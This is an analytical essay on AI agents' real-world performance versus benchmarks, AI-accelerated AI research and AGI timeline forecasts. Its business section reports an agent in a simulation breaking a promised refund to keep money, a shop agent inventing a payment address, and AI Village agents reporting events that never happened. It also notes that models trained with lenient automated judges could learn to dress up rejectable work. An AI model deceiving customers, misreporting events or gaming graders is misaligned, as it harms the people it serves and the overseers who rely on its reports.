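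*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". An agent can succeed at every task it is given and still be poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing. Success rates on delegated work don't measure that skill, because a person has already chosen the tasks.

### How large is the gap?

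OpenAI's two bands of tasks are enough to roughly estimate a time horizon like METR's. The table below treats the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and uses METR's logistic curve, drawn through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
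| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 50% horizon in the last column. The 80% estimate is much less reliable, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. If agents had done worse on the longer tasks in October, succeeding at 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be longer, at 28 minutes.

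Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, bases his critique of AI forecasts mainly on the 80% figures. He used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks and compared them with horizons he calculated from company data. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, which he took from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He also estimated that the best models had reached an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September 1, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

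Naam concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work, and that the gap is growing. He was already a skeptic, having argued in September against the idea that AI will soon improve itself explosively (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam, 2026). But he is surely right that data from real work should count for more than extrapolations from benchmarks.

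One of the three objections his essay responds to is that the ECI is a poor way to estimate a time horizon. This objection succeeds against the larger ratios but not the smaller ones, which can be calculated without the ECI. At the ratios Kwa and colleagues measured, METR's 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.75 hours, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That horizon is far below the 26.7 hours Naam estimated for September, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably much too high.

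Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible. But its lead would have to be more than a year to explain the gap. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons take 13 months to grow 12-fold and about 18 months to grow 33-fold. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is not that far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A lead of a few months would explain only a small part of the gap.

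A more serious objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers can remove tasks that nobody could do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that was never going to work. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the implied 80% horizon in October on the remaining tasks would be just over half an hour instead of 16 minutes. If 30% were impossible, it would be well over an hour. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share, and a modest one would remove much of the gap at 80%.

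Changes in what researchers delegate can distort the trend in either direction. If they give a better model work they used to do themselves, its success rate may stay flat even though it is doing much more. The success rate can also rise while the model stays the same, because researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate those. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures do not separate these changes from changes in ability.

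The gap may also arise because METR measures how long tasks take people new to the code, who can need 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would need, that difference alone could account for the 12-fold gap at 50%. In that case, the agents would be about as capable as METR's tests suggest.

Naam's ratios probably exaggerate how much worse agents are at real work, but an employer who takes "27 hours" to mean that an agent can do more than three days of an experienced employee's work will still be disappointed.

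### The same model on different tests

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, shows how much a model's apparent ability depends on the test. It scored 77% on the olympiad-style problems in FrontierScience, a set of more than 700 science questions, but 25% on the open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. The research tasks may have been harder, so this result alone doesn't show that open-endedness caused the lower score.

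GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, draws its tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert a little under half the time. GPT-5.2 later did so about 71% of the time. When models lost, it was often because they had not followed all the instructions.

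Yet GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which also compares AI work with a professional's. Human evaluators judge, by a paying client's standard, whether the AI's work is at least as good. The index consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, which its makers collected from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps.

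Much of the difference between 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index probably comes from what the model has to produce. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and come with the background material. Many Remote Labor Index projects require specialized visual or audio software, which agents still operate poorly. The low score is therefore evidence that AI can't yet do many remote jobs, but because the project briefs are often quite clear, it is weaker evidence about how AI handles vague goals.

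The best score has since risen to 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved it, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some of the improvement since the first results comes from better tools and more computing power. In the newer tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent critiqued each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

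The failures are often easy to miss at a quick look. Asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a much better model than earlier systems had, but the prongs were crudely rounded. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who saw only the picture might not have realized that the model was flawed.

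The projects also lack the link between time and difficulty that METR's method depends on, so no time horizon would describe models' performance on them well. Models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, and perhaps slightly better. They needed only minutes for some programming or digital art projects that take people hours, but couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

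AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is another test of office work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* lists it as part of the company's combined indexes and reports models' results on agentic knowledge work as Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. In the standard version of Elo, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons. These ratings show which model is better but not whether either is good enough, so two models that both produce unusable work can still be 300 points apart.

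### Agents in business

Unlike a single project, running a business tests how well an agent handles the later effects of its early decisions. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

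Some of Opus 4.6's conduct was worse than its financial results. For example, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Keeping the money may raise an agent's score because the simulation rewards profit, but the owner of a real shop would eventually lose customers or face legal trouble.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a real shop in Anthropic's office. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes how the agent sometimes made up the address of its payment account, so customers' money did not reach it. After employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. It once told an employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

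None of these mistakes involved a difficult problem. Any of the models that now prove theorems could explain why a shop should check its costs before setting prices. But the agent did not apply such knowledge without being asked, and it got no immediate feedback when it went wrong.

The models in the office shop were much weaker than today's, so we can infer little from their mistakes about what a current agent would do. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop and a café of its own. Real businesses contain surprises that no one would think to simulate, but each business is a single trial, and human employees can quietly correct mistakes that would otherwise count against the agent.

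The AI Village, a public experiment by the group AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a broad goal. In their first project, in 2025, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. They also lost a lot of time to ordinary websites and sometimes reported things that had not happened. In a group, one agent can act on another's false report, a problem that tests of individual agents can't detect.

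### Why quick checking matters

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call models "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple. The most common explanation is that reinforcement learning favors work that takes little time and money to grade.

Code can be graded much faster than business decisions. If a program can test code in one minute, a single computer can grade 1,440 attempts a day. If it takes a month to find out whether a shop's prices were sensible, an agent running the shop gets 12 grades a year. A simulated shop is much faster, but the agent then learns how simulated customers behave, and they may be more patient than real ones.

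Using another AI model to grade open-ended work can inflate the scores. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index with an automated judge that opened the files in real applications, inspected the work and decided whether a client would accept it. The Center adjusted the judge until its results for earlier models matched those of human evaluators, but it still accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

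People rejected about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge approved, even assuming it approved every project people accepted. A developer who trained a model with this judge would mostly reward work that clients would refuse, and the model could learn to make such work look better. The judge is still useful for comparing models, because it ranked them in nearly the right order.

Quick checks also help an agent while it is working. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again, but one that writes a business plan gets no error message. This advantage would remain even if agents were trained equally on both kinds of work. It may partly explain why agents do better on benchmarks than in everyday use.

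Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes how far AI can go with work of the first kind. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, AI systems completed programming tasks that would take a person a week, but they could not yet solve the hardest tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification, which he thinks probably work best in areas like coding. He also calls a 50% success rate a low bar.

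The difficulty of checking work explains only part of the problem. A computer can test much inference code quickly, yet OpenAI's agents did far worse at it than at monitoring training runs. Inference code has to fit into a large existing system, and an experienced engineer may know things about that system that nobody has written down. An agent that can't remember last week's work has to rediscover those things each time, and more tests would not fix that.

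Music transcription is another awkward case because a computer could grade it by comparing a transcription with the original score, so developers could presumably train models on it much as they do on mathematics. They may not have thought it worth the effort. If so, some of the gaps reflect developers' priorities and could close quickly once a company decided to work on them. Gaps in other tasks, such as running a business for years, can't be closed this quickly unless skill learned on checkable tasks carries over.

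### Is the gap closing?

Agents are quickly getting better at open-ended work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under eight months, and unassisted success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The claim that agents fail 97% of freelance projects is now out of date.

Agents' real work improved a great deal between March and October, but it seems to have fallen further behind their benchmark results. The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's data grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. At METR's pace of 3.6 months per doubling, it would have grown 3.8-fold, so by this estimate the gap widened by almost half. At 80% success, the gap widened about threefold, which supports Naam, but that calculation depends on the shaky extrapolation described above. Neither estimate accounts for changes in what researchers delegated.

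Better data would be expensive, because automated judges are unreliable on the newest models and people have to inspect the work. Even with 240 projects, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's score is nearly five percentage points either way. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" while they improve.

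Comparing agents is even harder when the task is running a whole business. Suppose one agent can keep a shop profitable for a year 60% of the time, and another 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 97 shops for each agent. The test would take a year, and by then newer models would probably have replaced both agents.

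## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Both estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic kept much of the evidence for them out of the published report.

Better AI models help people find improvements sooner, and the next models, which include those improvements, help even more. Researchers call this a research feedback loop, or recursive self-improvement. Most arguments for AGI within two years depend on it, because even METR's fast trend, extended at a constant rate, doesn't reach year-long software tasks until late 2028, and AI does worse on work that is hard to check. If the loop is strong, several years of progress at the old pace could happen in one year.

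### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose an AI researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If an agent makes her coding eight times as fast but helps with nothing else, work that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/8, or about 56 hours. Overall, she works about 1.78 times as fast.

She also needs computing power to test her ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that combines the two inputs:

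software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute, the computing power available for experiments, follows its previous trend, our researcher's company finds better methods 1.78^0.55, or about 1.37, times as fast. But models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If better methods account for two-thirds of progress and training compute grows at its usual rate, coding eight times as fast makes overall progress 2/3 × 1.37 + 1/3, or about 1.25, times as fast.

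In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) does this calculation in reverse, starting from a doubling of overall progress. She estimates that for AI to cause this, companies would have to find better methods two to three times as fast. She assumes that labor and research compute matter equally, so she squares that number, which means researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. It is worth more than having ten times as many employees, because they would have to coordinate with each other.

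Faster coding could never achieve this in the example, because the researcher would work only twice as fast even if coding took no time. The example may be too strict, since faster coding also changes what people try. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Kwa (2026) estimates that by the second quarter of 2026, coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, who were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree with his analysis, which assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old. The Decoder reported that Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

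### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

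Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

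That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The lower estimate could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

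The public data therefore show that Anthropic has probably sped up, but not by how much. METR's greater confidence comes from evidence readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

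METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is even more uncertain. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

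In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

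### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic's Mythos models, introduced in April 2026, belong to a larger class than its earlier Opus models. A one-time jump in scores from a larger model can look like a lasting change of pace. For example, if scores normally rise 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 15, scores rise twice as fast that year, even if the old pace then resumes.

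In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that it fitted the data quite well, but scores still rose about 1.6 times as fast after the jump as before it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a jump alone could explain the scores of the public models, but not those of the newer unreleased ones, which kept rising quickly. The increase therefore probably comes partly from one larger model and partly from a lasting acceleration.

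The acceleration could also be a delayed boost from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible explanation. A company can evidently speed up that much without much help from AI, so the timing of Anthropic's speed-up is weak evidence about its cause.

A third possibility is that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates from Greenblatt's model that doubling research compute above its usual trend would raise overall progress by 24%, even if AI helped no more than before. He argues that Anthropic would have been foolish not to buy more, since compute is worth more when researchers have more ideas to test. After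 accounting for the extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do and has no direct figures for what it did. If he is right, AI still caused some of the increase indirectly by making compute worth buying. But whether the gains come from better models or more computers matters for forecasts, because a company can give all its researchers a better model within days, whereas a new data center needs chips, power and a building.

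### How much faster do researchers think they are?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was a fourfold gain in output.

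Tadepalli tests such numbers by asking what researchers would give up to keep the AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast because of AI would rather lose 91% of its research compute than lose the AI. By a similar calculation, it would rather lose 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would make either trade.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That cut would slow software progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former rate. To make up for it, the newer AI would have to make researchers about 1.34 times as fast as they are with GPT-5.2. This measures only the gain from a year of newer models, since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the total benefit of AI should be larger. Even so, the 1.34 figure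 is hard to reconcile with a twelvefold speed-up unless Anthropic is far ahead or its staff overestimate badly.

People have overestimated how much AI speeds up their work before. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is weak evidence about today's much better models, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

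METR's follow-up trial found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR (2026) called the data unreliable in February. More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of those who benefited most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not accurately time people who ran several agents at once. These problems will get worse as agents improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

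In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The earlier date falls in the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value, with a median of threefold. That makes sense if people use some of the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. METR's staff gave lower estimates than other respondents.

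### How much of the research does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did its 26% instantly, and people would otherwise have done all of it, the company would finish its research and development only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead, but the work AI can't yet do still limits the overall speed.

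OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September and now aims, by March 2028, to build an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision. OpenAI reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure counts running time regardless of whether the work was useful. People continued to set research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

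Choosing good experiments is part of that planning, and models have become better at it. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models and experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

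This is some of the best evidence that the loop could become stronger, because it concerns judgment as well as coding. But the experts may not have been as good as the best researchers at leading companies, and tasks short enough for a study may not show who can choose a worthwhile year-long project. OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about their agents' research judgment in November.

### What could limit the loop

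Better judgment matters most if computing power is scarce. In Greenblatt's formula, getting 2.3 times as much out of every experiment is equivalent to having 2.3 times the computing power for research, and raises software progress by about 45%. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes others. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, then cut the computing power for Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Researchers clearly had plenty of other experiments waiting, because they quickly moved enough of them onto the free machines to offset about 85% of the reduction.

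Without more compute, speeding up researchers brings diminishing returns. Under the formula, making them ten times as fast raises software progress about 3.5-fold, and making them a hundred times as fast raises it about 12.6-fold. These figures may be too high, because the formula has no upper limit. If some experiments have to run for weeks on thousands of chips, even an infinitely fast researcher would have to wait for the results. But models might find experiments that answer the same questions with less compute, as TasteVal suggests.

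The other limit is that ideas get harder to find, so a fixed amount of help from AI speeds up progress only temporarily. If each improvement takes 10% more work than the one before, a company that makes ten improvements a year has to increase its research effort 2.6-fold over the year to keep that pace. If AI doubles its research effort, the company can start making improvements at a rate of 20 a year, but the work then also gets harder faster. To keep up the new rate for a year, the company would need to end the year with 5.2 times the effort it would have had without AI, and AI's help only doubles that effort.

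The loop of AI improving AI gains speed only if each round of improvement speeds up research more than it makes the next discovery harder. Nobody has measured that balance well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the details of that analysis.

### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

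The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes companies fully automating coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. At the time, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its members' median forecasts were later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. The group nevertheless moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. These were mainly for the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 in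 April, and to November 2027 in August.

Some of the April change was a matter of judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered from three years to one the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast date about six months earlier.

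In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time is right but the present speed-up is only 1.2, the highest figure from METR's follow-up trial, the date is only about a year later. The group's members still disagreed widely. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

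METR's assessment led to the biggest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. They now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They used several methods:

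| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the loop | Sometime in 2027 |
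| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about, for example, how hard coding is to automate. The group kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and half of those reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

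This filtering is reasonable if the model is basically sound. But before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Events may be following one of the model's rarer paths, or the model may be wrong, in which case its rare paths are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

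The agreement between the methods is also weaker support than it appears, because several rely on Anthropic's reports about itself or on METR's estimate, so one error could shift them all. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of a twofold acceleration, AI's contribution would be below 1.5-fold, and the filter would keep a different and probably slower set of futures. OpenAI, which knows its own research well and has strong reasons to sound ambitious, has a later and less demanding goal of a supervised automated researcher in March 2028.

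Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This goes beyond automating AI research, and there is less evidence for it. METR studied how quickly one company was improving its models on well-specified tasks. Tadepalli points out that its findings provide no evidence on whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research could quickly learn work for which data are scarce and results are slow to arrive.

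## What could keep general AI further off?

In March 2025, a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) found that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that they pointed to diminishing returns from hardware efficiency and high-quality training data.

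The survey records what researchers thought before coding agents became widely useful and before AI solved famous open problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software. He predicted in early 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. The respondents may still have been right in a narrow sense, because large-scale reinforcement learning was a new approach at the time, not just an extension of existing ones.

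### Learning on the job

Language models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A new employee is often little use in her first week but hard to replace after a year, because by then she knows which customers complain about everything and which mistakes she tends to make. A language model's training ends before it starts work, so on its thousandth day in a shop it is the same model as on its first, apart from any notes it has kept.

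The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this his main argument for later dates. Patel (2025) wrote that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it was genuinely hard to get humanlike labor out of them, and that stodgy managers were not to blame. That December, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added that developers were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a browser or building financial models in Excel. This would make little sense if they were close to a system that could learn such things at work, as people do. (A company might still do both, because it needs something to sell in the meantime.)

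Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said this was most of a decade away.

But Patel has not withdrawn his argument about learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 still can't be his video editor. He now expects the gap to close sooner because he thinks AI will soon match the best human AI researchers, and then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. His new date depends on this research feedback loop, so someone who doubts the loop can still accept his old argument.

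The programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents, a narrower question than AGI. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was a decade away and that the "year of agents" would take ten years. Willison (2025) pointed out that by an agent Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern. Two months later Karpathy tried the newest coding agents and called them a "powerful alien tool", but he did not give a new date for AGI when he said this.

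The agents that impressed Karpathy still could not learn on the job. Wiblin found no progress on continual learning in the months before they appeared. He thinks more data and computing power had made mistakes at each step rare enough that delegating a well-specified task saved time. Agents can evidently become more useful without continual learning. It is less clear that this will work for a job that lasts years, where much of what an employee needs to know is never in the instructions.

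### Learning from few examples and in unfamiliar situations

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), Yann LeCun still considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report on Yann LeCun's views, gives his estimates of how much data language models and children take in. Almost all the public text on the internet comes to 20–30 trillion tokens, or 60–90 terabytes at three bytes per token, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in about as much raw data by sight alone as the largest models take in as text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce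 human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what a child learns about objects, causes and space.

Byte counts are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye sees in one second repeats the second before, and blind children develop general intelligence without those 115 terabytes. The leading models also take in images and sound, so an argument about text alone applies only partly to them. LeCun's figures also weaken another argument for later dates, that people learn from far less data than machines do. That argument is stronger if limited to language, since no child hears the trillions of words that models train on.

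Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a broader problem in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to something new. A teenager who can work the till in one shop can usually manage in another within a few hours. If a model needs thousands of practice attempts for each variation of a task, developers will have to prepare training for every part of the economy.

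The best evidence against this is GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Patel, however, still counts how quickly people master new video games among their main advantages over AI. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, by next year. Yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he evidently does not think games are the main obstacle. Even if AI could beat every game on Steam, the two sides might not be much closer to agreement.

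According to Voss, François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Systems built on language models have since scored close to full marks on ARC-AGI-2. These scores can't show what researchers might have achieved without that focus, but language models have turned out to be a much better route than his remark implied. However, if Gary Marcus is right that added tools explain much of the recent progress, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself has learned to generalize.

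### Original insight

Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof. But in an essay that Patel quotes, he finds very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions" or open up deep new fields. In a paper that IT之家 describes, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind similarly argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. He thinks AI needs to build physical intuition by running simulations before it derives formulas.

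The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture fits this description fairly well. Wiblin explains that the model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture, worked through them until one was left, and persisted with that one. The proof used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few were trying to disprove it, and one who began the same approach gave up because it was so laborious. Wiblin would have been more impressed by a sudden new way of seeing the problem. He was speaking in July, before an AI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward.

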